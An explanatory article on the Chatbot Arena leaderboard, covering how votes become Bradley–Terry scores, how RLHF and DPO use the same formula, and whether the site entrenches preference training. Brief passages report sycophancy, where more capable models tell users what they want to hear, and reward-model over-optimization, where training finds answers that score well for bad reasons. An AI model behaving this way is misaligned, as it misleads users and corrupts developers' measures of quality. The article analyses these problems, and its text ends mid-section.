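# Chatbot Arena and the hold of preference-based training on AI developers

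## Preference training, vote-based leaderboards and the claim that one entrenches the other

Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the answer they like better. The site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS. LMSYS grew out of a collaboration between five universities, including UC Berkeley and Stanford, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper critical of the site. The site was later renamed LMArena and has been called Arena since January 2026. By 21 August 2026, its main table, for text, ranked 394 models using more than 7.9 million votes, according to *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*, a survey of the site's rankings by the Iranian agency Mehr News.

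Companies that build chatbots use the same kind of choice to train their models. A newly built language model only predicts text, and post-training turns it into a usable assistant. A large part of post-training is preference training, in which developers show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and adjust the model to write more answers of that kind. A company that does this well should expect to rank well on Arena, since Arena also counts preferences.

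Critics argue that Chatbot Arena entrenches preference training. A high rank brings prestige, they say, which encourages laboratories to keep refining their preference training instead of exploring methods that votes do not reward, so preference training persists even where another method might work better. Whether the critics are right depends on how the voting, scoring and training work.

### One battle

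A visitor to Chatbot Arena can make any request, such as for help with a letter to a landlord. In a comparison called a battle, the site draws two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of Arena's votes, lists four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The visitor can keep chatting with the same pair before voting. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and then draws new models for the next request, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but only votes on anonymous models count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Some of the anonymous models have code names because developers enter models that they have not yet released.

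Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask people to compare answers because a large crowd of strangers is unlikely to agree on a grading scale, but anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. To keep the models anonymous, they discard conversations in which the name of a model or its maker appears. They also pair closely matched models more often, since these comparisons provide more statistical information than lopsided ones.

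A vote does not record the voter's reasons. Someone who asks a tax question may not know which of two confident answers is right, and the procedure does not require them to find out. The roughly 243,000 conversations that Chiang and colleagues had collected by January 2024 averaged 1.3 turns, so most visitors voted after a single exchange.

### From votes to a score

To turn the votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating the strength of competitors from the results of their matches. It gives every competitor one number, and only the difference between two numbers matters:

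P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the strengths of A and B. If they are equal, the exponent is zero and each side wins half the time. As a rises above b, the probability that A wins approaches one. A computer then searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Chiang and colleagues weight the votes so that pairs the platform drew often do not count for more than pairs it drew rarely. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

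Arena first used the Elo system from chess, which updates ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight, because people's playing strength changes. LMSYS's blog post *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that the site switched to the Bradley–Terry model in December 2023 because most language models don't change after release and the full history of votes is available. Under Bradley–Terry, the order of battles doesn't affect the ratings. Because the model assumes that each competitor's strength is fixed, the team had to stop pooling votes for different versions of one product. When it separated two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, the older one rated about 50 points higher. LMSYS could not immediately tell whether voters really preferred the older version or whether the voters and opponents had changed in the meantime.

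The points come from a rescaling. Arena's notebook code, which the tutorial *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces, works in powers of ten, with a scale of 400 and a starting value of 1000. That puts the scores in the range familiar from chess, and Arena calls the change "purely cosmetic". On this scale the formula reads:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(lead of A in points / 400))

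If A leads B by 35 points, dividing the lead by 400 gives 0.0875, and ten to the power of −0.0875 is about 0.82, so A should win 1/1.82 of their battles, or 55%. A lead of 100 points gives 1/1.56, or 64%. Leads add up, so if A is 100 points above B and B is 35 above C, A is 135 above C and should win about 69% of their battles, even if the two have never been compared directly.

These margins are modest, and the scores at the top of the table are close together. In the week to 29 November 2026, the leading text model had 1527 points, the 17th 1490 and the 30th 1482, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest from the Chinese technology site ITHome. By the formula, the leader should beat the 30th model in only 56% of battles. If the developer of the 17th model had made its answers just attractive enough to win 55% of battles against the old version, the model would have gained 35 points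 and moved up to second, provided the other scores stayed the same. The leader's score, based on 4,255 votes, had a margin of error of 10 points either way, and ITHome treats models whose scores differ by less than the error as tied.

An Arena score is relative. Adding 200 points to every model would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the score doesn't measure how good the answers are in absolute terms. It also effectively assumes a single average voter. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six imaginary models, which sixty per cent of users rank from a down to f and forty per cent rank in reverse. Bradley–Terry then places a, b and c on top, although they are the three models that the forty per cent like least. A different population, in which everyone's favourite is among a, b and c, could produce the same pairwise results and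 therefore the same ranking. A model that a large minority loves and the rest dislike therefore ends up near the bottom, which affects what a developer can gain by building one.

### How preference training works

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it at OpenAI to turn GPT-3, a text predictor, into an assistant named InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The team trained GPT-3 on these answers, using about 13,000 prompts, and the resulting model was the starting point for the rest of the training.

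Next came the comparisons. For about 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked several answers from the models, and the team used the rankings to build a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people will like an answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the usual construction: engineers take a language model, remove the final layer that chooses the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. During training the network scores both the preferred and the rejected answer, and the engineers adjust it to reduce

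−log [ 1 / (1 + e^−(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)) ]

The expression in brackets is the Bradley–Terry probability that the preferred answer wins. The loss is large when the network scores the rejected answer higher, and it shrinks toward zero as the preferred answer's lead grows. As with the strengths on Arena, only the difference between two scores is meaningful.

Finally Ouyang and colleagues trained the assistant against the reward model. The assistant wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, for which no human labels were needed, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (PPO, for proximal policy optimization) changed the assistant so that high-scoring answers became likelier. A reward model is only a rough copy of its raters, however, and an assistant that trains against it for long enough will find answers that score well for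 bad reasons. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, whose purpose, as *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) puts it in an outline of how OpenAI trained ChatGPT, is to limit such over-optimization:

training reward = score − β × log (probability of the answer now / probability under the starting model)

The constant β sets how heavily a model is penalised for moving away from the starting model during training. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of training methods, used 0.05 in most of its runs. At that setting, an answer that has become a thousand times likelier than it was under the starting model loses about 0.35 from its score. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size means the higher-scoring answer is preferred 59% of the time. With their largest reward models, the researchers lowered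 β to 0.0325 because they reasoned that a better reward model is harder to exploit, so the penalty could be weaker.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons as RLHF but trains the model on them directly, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, again with the starting model as the reference. DPO is simpler to run than RLHF.

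### One formula, two uses

The leaderboard and the reward model both fit the Bradley–Terry formula to records of people choosing between two answers. Arena estimates one number for each model, while a laboratory's reward model produces one for each answer. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) compare the two uses in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* and find that the statistical situations differ a good deal.

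| | Leaderboard | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a number | Each model | Each answer to a prompt |
| Comparisons available | Over 26,000 per model on average, in a set of 130 models and 1.7 million votes | Typically one per answer |
| New cases | No prediction needed | Must score answers that nobody has rated |
| Source of the estimate | The model's own record of wins and losses | Features of the text, learned across many answers |

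One comparison per answer is too little to estimate each answer's strength from its own record, so the reward model has to learn which features of a text go with winning and use them to score new texts. This makes it useful for training, but it may also give a bad answer a high score for having a feature that often accompanies good ones.

Sun and colleagues add that laboratories do not strictly need the Bradley–Terry formula. Any score that ranks the better of two answers higher is enough to choose between them, and an ordinary classifier can supply one. The shared mathematics is therefore a weaker link between Arena and preference training than the shared data, since a laboratory could give up Bradley–Terry and still train toward human choices.

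Preference training should raise a model's rank on Arena. A developer collects comparisons from people whose tastes resemble those of Arena's voters, on requests like the ones they type. The reward model learns to predict which answers win, and training makes such answers more common, so the model wins more of its battles and its score rises. In the experiments of Ouyang and colleagues, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a baseline trained only on demonstrations about 73% of the time. An effect of that size would be a lead of roughly 175 points on Arena's scale. The conversion is only indicative, because the raters were OpenAI's contractors and the prompts came mostly from its customers. But contractors who had contributed nothing to the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, so the model had learned something more general than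 the tastes of the people who supplied that data.

How far this applies to Arena depends on how closely the training data reflect the site's voters and prompts, and the match can be very close. Arena tells visitors on its *How It Works* page that it shares some of their feedback with model developers.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it their target. A reward model's score is a proxy for human raters' judgments, and an Arena score is a proxy for usefulness. With enough effort, a developer can raise either score while what it is meant to measure stays the same or gets worse.

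### The claim in four steps

The mechanism explains why preference training and Arena fit together. Entrenchment is a larger claim, about how companies behave, and it needs all of the following to be true:

1. Votes favour answers from preference-tuned models.
2. A high rank pays.
3. Developers respond by training toward votes.
4. In doing so they neglect methods that votes do not reward, and they persist in this.

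Step 1 looks almost true by construction, but it has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, votes favour preference-tuned models only to the extent that their answers are more useful. If so, a leaderboard that rewards these models is working as intended. InstructGPT, for example, won votes partly because it was a better assistant. On tasks where the answer should contain only information the user had supplied, it made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). The critics need the strong reading, on which preference training adds features that win votes without making answers better, such as extra length or a flattering tone. Researchers can test this by correcting scores for length and formatting, as Arena does with its "style control", or by having experts check the winning answers. The strong reading becomes less plausible if the advantage survives such checks,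 or if models that are strong because of other kinds of training rank just as high.

Evidence for step 2 has to come from outside the leaderboard, from customers, investors and the press. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, write that rankings affect which models people use, how much publicity a company gets, funding decisions and ultimately revenue. They give this as the reason for studying vote manipulation, but their experiments measure the manipulation, not these effects, so the claim still needs support. The best support would be a case in which a model's rank changed for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as a change in the scoring rules, and its sales or its developer's funding followed. If buyers turn out to choose by price or their own trials and ignore such changes in rank, a high rank would bring little more than brief publicity.

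Step 3 concerns motives, which are hard to observe. LMArena, as the site then called itself, told its users that their preferences had "already changed how models are trained" and what laboratories work on next. The company has good reason to believe this and to want others to believe it. Stronger evidence would be a developer's own account of training on Arena votes, or a model whose Arena score jumps while its results on other tests stay the same. Even that evidence would have to rule out ordinary commercial motives, because a company that sells a chatbot wants its customers to like the answers and would collect comparisons and train on them even if no leaderboard existed. OpenAI did this before Chatbot Arena existed. Ouyang and colleagues published the method in March 2022, more than a year before Arena opened, so Arena cannot have created preference training. At most, it has led laboratories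 to do more of it or to tailor it to Arena's voters.

The claim depends on step 4, which is the hardest to test because it concerns work that laboratories did not do. It would gain support if a laboratory had dropped or delayed a promising method because it lowered the laboratory's Arena ranking, or if companies that cared less about the ranking had adopted alternatives sooner. Heavy investment in such alternatives when Arena was most prestigious would count against it. The most obvious alternative to examine is training with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, replaces human preference. That preference training has persisted does not settle the question, since a method can also last because it works. A developer could also accept everything up to step 3 and tune the last stage of its training for votes, yet still spend most of its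 research budget on something else. This would distort the finished product, perhaps seriously, but would not have held back other methods.

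## How a voting site became the standard measure of chatbots, 2023–2025

In March 2023 the researchers who would soon start Arena released Vicuna, a chatbot they had made by training Meta's language model LLaMA further on conversations that users had shared. They wanted to compare it with the other open chatbots appearing every week, and at first they had GPT-4 grade the answers. When LMSYS announced Arena on 3 May 2023, about a week after opening the site, it explained that this method gave the researchers no practical way to keep adding new models to a common ranking. They also found it very difficult to write a program that could recognise a good answer to an open-ended request, so they asked the public to judge the answers.

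The first leaderboard covered nine open models and about 4,700 votes from one week. Vicuna came first with 1169 points, and LLaMA-13B, the model it was built on, came eighth with 932. Under the formula for Arena scores, a model with a 237-point lead should win about 80% of battles against the lower-scoring model. Vicuna was the group's own model, but the votes were blind, and the group published the results and calculations for others to check.

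### What fixed tests missed

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used the same two models to show what existing tests overlooked. They asked both models a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, about what happens when the US central bank buys bonds. Both answered correctly that the money supply increases. The researchers then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B repeated that the money supply would increase, while Vicuna described the effects on interest rates, prices and jobs. MMLU includes only the first question, so it would rate the two models equally.

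Another weakness of fixed tests is that their questions may appear in the models' training data, since developers train on most of the text available online. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* gives this as the reason for building "another eval". Visitors to Arena supply new questions all the time. Chiang and colleagues add that many complex tasks have no single correct answer to test against.

Fixed tests also leave less room to measure improvement as scores approach the maximum. Scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 31% in 2023 to 87% in 2025, according to ZDNet Korea. Votes don't have this limit because visitors can expect more as models improve, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* reports that their standards did rise.

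The founders might have preferred experts to a crowd. Co-founder Ion Stoica recalled that he had asked experts to evaluate models and that almost all had declined for lack of time, ZDNet Korea reports. Another co-founder, Anastasios Angelopoulos, defended the crowd on principle, saying that people can have valuable opinions without a doctorate.

### How informative a vote is

An open crowd's ability to judge AI models depends partly on what it asks them. Chiang and colleagues sorted the visitors' prompts by topic and found about 600 clusters, the largest holding only 1% of the total. Some topics separated models far better than others. GPT-4 beat the weaker Llama-2-70b 97% of the time on 30 prompts about programming games in Python but only 53% of the time on 30 prompts about films, as judged by another version of GPT-4. A ranking therefore depends on the mix of requests, and a crowd that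 mostly asks easy questions will make models look more alike than they are.

To check the votes, the team selected 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. Berkeley graduate students served as experts and judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

| | Against Llama-2-13B | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
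|---|---|---|
| Visitors agree with expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Visitors agree with expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The two experts agree | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, visitors | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality, since visitors agreed with experts nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other. The agreement rates flatter the crowd, however, because GPT-4-Turbo was much the better model and everyone usually picked it. Suppose two judges never read the answers and simply chose GPT-4-Turbo as often as the visitors and expert 1 did in the battles against Llama-2-13B. They would agree in

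0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 75%

of cases, and the real figure was 73%. In the other three comparisons between visitors and an expert, actual agreement was 5 to 12 percentage points higher than this kind of chance agreement. The calculation ignores ties, which would lower the chance figure, so it is only a rough guide. It does suggest that one vote tells us little about which of two particular answers is better.

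A ranking can be sound even when individual votes are unreliable, because random errors cancel out over thousands of battles. In this test, visitors and experts all put GPT-4-Turbo ahead. But errors that many voters share do not cancel out, and the win rates suggest one such error. GPT-4-Turbo's 81% win rate against Llama-2-13B among visitors corresponds to a lead of about 254 Arena points, while the experts' rates correspond to 329 and 370. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in agreement between crowd and experts to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. If that also explains the difference in win rates, voters who do not check facts underrate accurate models, and developers gain less from improving accuracy.

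The test also used pairs in which one model was much stronger than the other, whereas the models at the top of the leaderboard are close. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, acting as a judge, agreed with human raters about 70% of the time when two models were closely matched and nearly 100% of the time when one was far stronger. If agreement among human raters follows the same pattern, the votes are least reliable for the leading models, whose order attracts the most attention.

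Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models, and they warned that a chat website might not reflect how people use models at work or in specialist fields. Their study measured helpfulness but not safety.

### A rank worth announcing

By January 2024 about 90,000 people had voted, and Chiang and colleagues described the leaderboard as one of the most cited in the field. They counted one to two thousand votes a day, with spikes when they added models or updated the ranking. Launches therefore brought voters to the site, which gave the new models publicity. In December 2024 a *Wall Street Journal* headline called Arena "the AI Industry's Obsession", according to the references in the encyclopedia entry *Arena (AI platform)*. LMArena's *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)* reports that by April 2025 Arena had evaluated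 more than 400 models, and that more than 300 of its evaluations took place before a model's release.

Google's promotion of Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest example of how much a laboratory valued its rank. At a company event in May 2025, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, presented the model and told the audience that it ranked first in every category of the leaderboard. This account comes from ZDNet Korea, whose article carries a note that its writers used AI tools, but an independent press report from the same spring, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, also lists Gemini 2.5 Pro in first place, followed by OpenAI's o3 and ChatGPT-4o and xAI's Grok 3. Google presumably mentioned the rank because it expected the audience to care.

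*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) goes further, stating that consumers, investors and technology companies treat such rankings as a credible and economically relevant signal. It cites one publication for each group, including a 2025 post from Alibaba's cloud business. These citations are reasonable evidence that people pay attention to the rankings, but they don't show how many customers or how much investment a higher rank brings.

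Other groups copied the format. *LitReview Arena* (2026) applies it to software that writes literature reviews, and calls blind comparison with chess-style scores the "now-standard recipe". It also describes SciArena, a version for questions about scientific literature. Alibaba launched its own image-generation arena together with its model Qwen-Image. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), that arena collects votes from more than 200 evaluators and reports a model's score only after at least 10,000 comparisons. The survey calls arena rankings the "de facto gold standard" for comparing image models overall.

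Sam Hind, a researcher at the University of Manchester, calls this spread "arena-ization" and studies it as a social phenomenon. His *Gaming the Arena* (2025) is a technography of Arena, a close description of how the technology works and how people use it, organised around five themes. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the study, lists them as the critique of benchmarks, the limits of expertise, the problem of scoring at scale, the search for users' attention and participation, and the battle format.

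Hind argues that a desire for attention drives the trend. Companies need attention inside and outside the AI community to scale up and sell their products, and a contest with a winner attracts more of it than a table of test results. He calls developers' efforts to gain that attention "arena gaming". According to ZDNet Korea's account of the study, he fears that small changes in rank will begin to look like progress, so developers will concentrate on edging past the leader instead of making models more useful, and collecting user preferences will become a central strategy of the industry.

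His argument supplies a motive that the entrenchment claim needs, because a laboratory that wants attention has a reason to care about its rank even if no customer ever uses the ranking to choose a chatbot. But a close description of one platform can't establish how much laboratories changed their training in response. Announcing a rank takes almost no effort, and a company could boast about first place in May without having planned for it the previous autumn.

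Some developers also publicly distanced themselves from Arena. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison quoted a speaker from Meta who said the company had been basing its models on how people use its own assistant. The speaker said tests like Arena were often skewed toward uses that differ from what "any normal person does in your product".

### Machines that stand in for voters

Arena is hard to use for developing training methods because every data point needs a human vote. *Visual Generation in the New Era* points out that this makes it impossible to test one small change after another. *LitReview Arena* adds that visitors' questions change over time and that other researchers can't easily reproduce the results. A researcher who wants to compare ten versions of a training recipe within a few days needs a faster test.

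Within weeks of the launch, Arena's founders, Zheng and colleagues, proposed solving this by using a strong language model as the judge. They reasoned that such models had often been trained with RLHF and so already reflected human preferences. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and role play. Each question has a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades every answer out of ten. By June 2023 the leaderboard showed a model's MT-Bench and MMLU scores next to its Arena rating (LMArena, *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 8)*).

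Two other proxy benchmarks became common. AlpacaEval uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers with those of a reference model and reports how often the model wins. The makers of Arena-Hard, from 2024, selected 500 difficult prompts that visitors had typed into the voting site and had GPT-4 compare each answer with one from another version of GPT-4. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) reports their finding that Arena-Hard's results matched Arena's human votes better than those of other commonly used automatic tests. In its own experiments, the paper treated the votes as the ground truth and rated AI judges by how well they agreed with them.

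The case for using AI models as judges was strong. In a sample of 3,000 Arena votes from 2023, GPT-4 agreed with the visitor 87% of the time when neither called a tie. With ties included, it agreed 64% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On MT-Bench questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with expert raters 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. When raters disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its reasoning, and the raters were willing to change their choice in 34% of these cases.

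Zheng and colleagues also documented how the judges went wrong:

- **Order.** When the researchers swapped the positions of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, and the first version of Anthropic's Claude only 24%. Their remedy was to ask twice and count a win only if the judge preferred the same answer in both positions.
- **Length.** They took 23 answers that contained a list and padded each one with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred the padded version in 21 cases, GPT-4 in two.
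- **Correctness.** GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to simple mathematics problems in 14 of 20 trials, including problems it could solve when asked directly. Giving it a reference solution cut the failures to three.

These judges date from 2023, and later models are much better at mathematics. But when *JudgeBench* (2024) tested whether AI judges pick the better of two answers, GPT-4o with Arena-Hard's instructions was right only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

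Researchers working on training methods adopted these tests anyway. They compared DPO and its many later variants largely by win rate, typically training the same starting model in several ways and reporting which version the AI judge preferred on AlpacaEval, MT-Bench or Arena-Hard. The Chatbot Arena leaderboard also gave such methods publicity. In December 2023 LMSYS announced that Tulu-2-DPO-70B, a model trained with DPO, was one of the two new leaders among open models.

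A results table from Zheng and colleagues shows how much a researcher could gain on such a test. They trained LLaMA-7B further on different amounts of conversation, teaching it to imitate good answers without using preferences, and tested each version on MMLU and MT-Bench.

| Model | Further training (tokens of text) | MMLU, % correct | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2 | 2.74 |
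| Vicuna-7B, selected conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B, first exchanges only | 184 million | 44.1 | 6.04 |
| Vicuna-7B, all conversations | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |

Training on about 3,000 selected conversations more than doubled the MT-Bench score but raised MMLU by only two points. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a small, high-quality dataset quickly teaches a model a style that GPT-4, and probably people, will rate highly, but adds little knowledge. Training on the full dataset, which was nearly 80 times larger, raised MMLU by another ten points but barely changed the MT-Bench score, so a researcher using only MT-Bench would have seen little reason to go beyond the 3,000 conversations.

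The gain still had value, because an assistant that answers the question is more useful than one that rambles, as the untrained LLaMA often did. MT-Bench scores also reflected large differences in ability, with GPT-3.5 at 7.94 and GPT-4 at 8.99. Zheng and colleagues recommended using both kinds of test because neither alone could determine a model's quality. When a field reports mainly preference scores, a method that only improves the style of the answers can look like a breakthrough, while one that improves knowledge without changing the style earns little credit.

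In 2024 researchers showed that a program that returns the same empty answer to every question could score highly on automatic tests of this kind. Human voters would reject such an answer at once, so the result reveals a weakness in the AI judges but isn't evidence about Arena's own votes. A high win rate on a proxy benchmark is therefore weak evidence for a training method unless someone has read the answers.

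Proxy benchmarks may therefore have extended Arena's influence to people who never submitted a model to it. A university group that tuned its method on Arena-Hard was optimizing for an imitation of Arena voters' judgments, whether or not it cared about the leaderboard. This influence matters as much to the entrenchment claim as corporate prestige does, because new methods often start in academic papers. But researchers also used these benchmarks because automatic scores were cheap and convenient. They would have wanted such scores even without Arena, and GPT-4 had graded Vicuna's answers before the site opened.

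### Preference as a measure of alignment

Researchers often treat human preference as a measure of alignment, or how well a system follows its users' intentions. High scores from voters and AI judges therefore came to count as evidence of alignment, a central goal of AI safety. But if a preference score mostly reflects how capable a model is, a company could build a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, named after this practice, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how much scope there was for it.

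They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. From these they computed one capability score per model, using the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most (the first principal component). This score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then checked whether benchmarks associated with safety ranked the models in the same order as the capability score. On every benchmark, a higher score meant a safer model. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 100% when two orders are identical, zero when they are unrelated and −100% when one is the reverse of the other. They repeated the comparison using the amount of computation used to train each model in place of its capability score.

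| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Answers an AI judge rates highly | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Arena | Answers visitors prefer | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Sycophancy | Resistance to repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |

For comparison, ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Arena's correlation with capability was slightly lower, and MT-Bench's was much higher. Ren and colleagues conclude that both behave much like capability tests, and that a laboratory can improve its results on them without making its models safer. They recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability.

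This result supports Arena's defenders in one respect. The ranking correlates substantially with scores on mathematics and reasoning, and the correlation would be weak if votes mainly rewarded charm. A laboratory could climb the ranking by building a more capable model, which is what most people would want it to encourage. The strong version of the critics' first step is that votes favour features which do not make answers better. On this evidence, that can explain at most part of the ranking.

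Arena scores share only about 39% of their variation with measured capability, a figure found by squaring the correlation between the two. The rest could come from tone, length, the mix of prompts, helpfulness that exams miss, or chance. For MT-Bench the share is about 62%, so in this sample the automatic judge's scores tracked capability more closely than the human votes did.

The sycophancy result should worry both sides, because the more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. A laboratory therefore could not count on general progress to remove the problem. Ren and colleagues did not test whether sycophantic models also did better on Arena, and larger models could simply tend to be both more sycophantic and higher-scoring.

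The range of models in the study also limits what we can conclude from the Arena figure. They ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, to Mixtral 8x22B, which has well over a hundred billion. Differences in ability across such a wide range are bound to affect the votes. The few leading models are much closer in ability, so the correlation among them could be far weaker, and differences in style could decide their order.

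## Which answers win votes, 2024–2026

In July 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, and by late August it shared sixth place on Arena with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, said that people who followed the field would have expected the model to be nowhere near the top three in a ranking of peak ability. LMSYS released a selection of the model's battles so that anyone could see how it had won. After reading them, Interconnects attributed the wins to GPT-4o-mini breaking its answers into lists and short lines, and to Claude refusing slightly too many requests.

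A visitor gets nothing from a refusal, so a vote for the other answer is usually a judgment about usefulness, unless the model should have refused. A list may contain no more information than the paragraph it replaces, so a vote for it may reflect only presentation. LMSYS changed the scoring to find out how much presentation affected votes.

### Correcting for length and formatting

The method, which LMSYS called style control, adds the visible differences between two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how it works:

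1. For each battle, count four things in both answers: the length in tokens (words or pieces of words), the headings, the passages in bold and the lists.
2. Turn each pair of counts into a relative difference, (A − B) / (A + B). Answers of 500 and 520 tokens then differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases.
3. Rescale these differences so that one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary across battles.
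4. Add them to the formula, each with its own weight.

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + w₁ × length + w₂ × headings + w₃ × bold + w₄ × lists))

LMSYS estimates the four weights together with the model strengths. It can separate the two because a model's answers vary from battle to battle. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer, the length weight rises, and the model's strength no longer includes that advantage.

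LMSYS ran the regression with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone.

| Feature | Weight, all four | In Arena points | Weight, formatting only | Weight, length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 0.111 | – |
| Headings | 0.024 | 4 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 | 0.056 | – |

One unit of strength in this formula equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points, on the ranking's scale. If two equally strong models format their answers alike, but one answer is longer by one standard deviation, the longer answer should win 1 / (1 + e^−0.249) = 56% of the time, as if its model led by 43 points. In late November 2026, the top-ranked model led the 30th by only slightly more than that.

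Formatting looks important only when the regression leaves out length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so without a term for length the lists get the credit for it. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor and the rest secondary. Its ranking changed as follows:

| Model | Uncorrected rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
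| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models fell and the two Claude models rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place and GPT-4o-mini dropped from fourth to 11th. LMSYS also counted Llama 3.1 405B among the clear winners, but its overall rank did not change, and it gained one place on hard prompts. Ranks exaggerate these shifts because the scores were close together and five models had been tied for sixth place.

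The correction can also go too far, because ordinary votes show that longer answers win but not that length is the reason. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question on which one model writes out its steps. The steps make the answer longer and probably better, and the regression may attribute some of that improvement to length. LMSYS hoped to settle the question with randomised trials that would vary length and formatting.

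Other data support this. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, opened a rival voting leaderboard in September 2025. Its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* found strong preferences for longer and more heavily formatted answers, and the leaderboard's ranking corrects for length, formatting and loading time. In a personal blog post about 140,000 Arena battles, Liu (2026) found that capability decided the uneven matches and formatting decided the close ones. A blog post without peer review is weak evidence on its own, but this result is to be expected when the leading models' scores are so close.

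By August 2025 the correction was the usual setting on Arena. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records an exception that month for the search leaderboard, which ranks models that look things up online. It would use the plain Bradley–Terry formula for the time being because style affected votes differently there. The exception points to a limitation of the method. Its single weight for length describes an average over many kinds of request, so a model could still gain by writing at length only where voters like it.

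In May 2026 Arena used the same technique to adjust for two biases unrelated to how an answer is written, adding a term for each. It had begun turning a tenth of its ordinary one-to-one chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the chat.

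### Tone

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended style control to emojis and tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Tone is harder to count than headings or tokens, so they had one of Google's Gemini models sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. The descriptions of the most positive tone included "extremely enthusiastic" and "highly encouraging".

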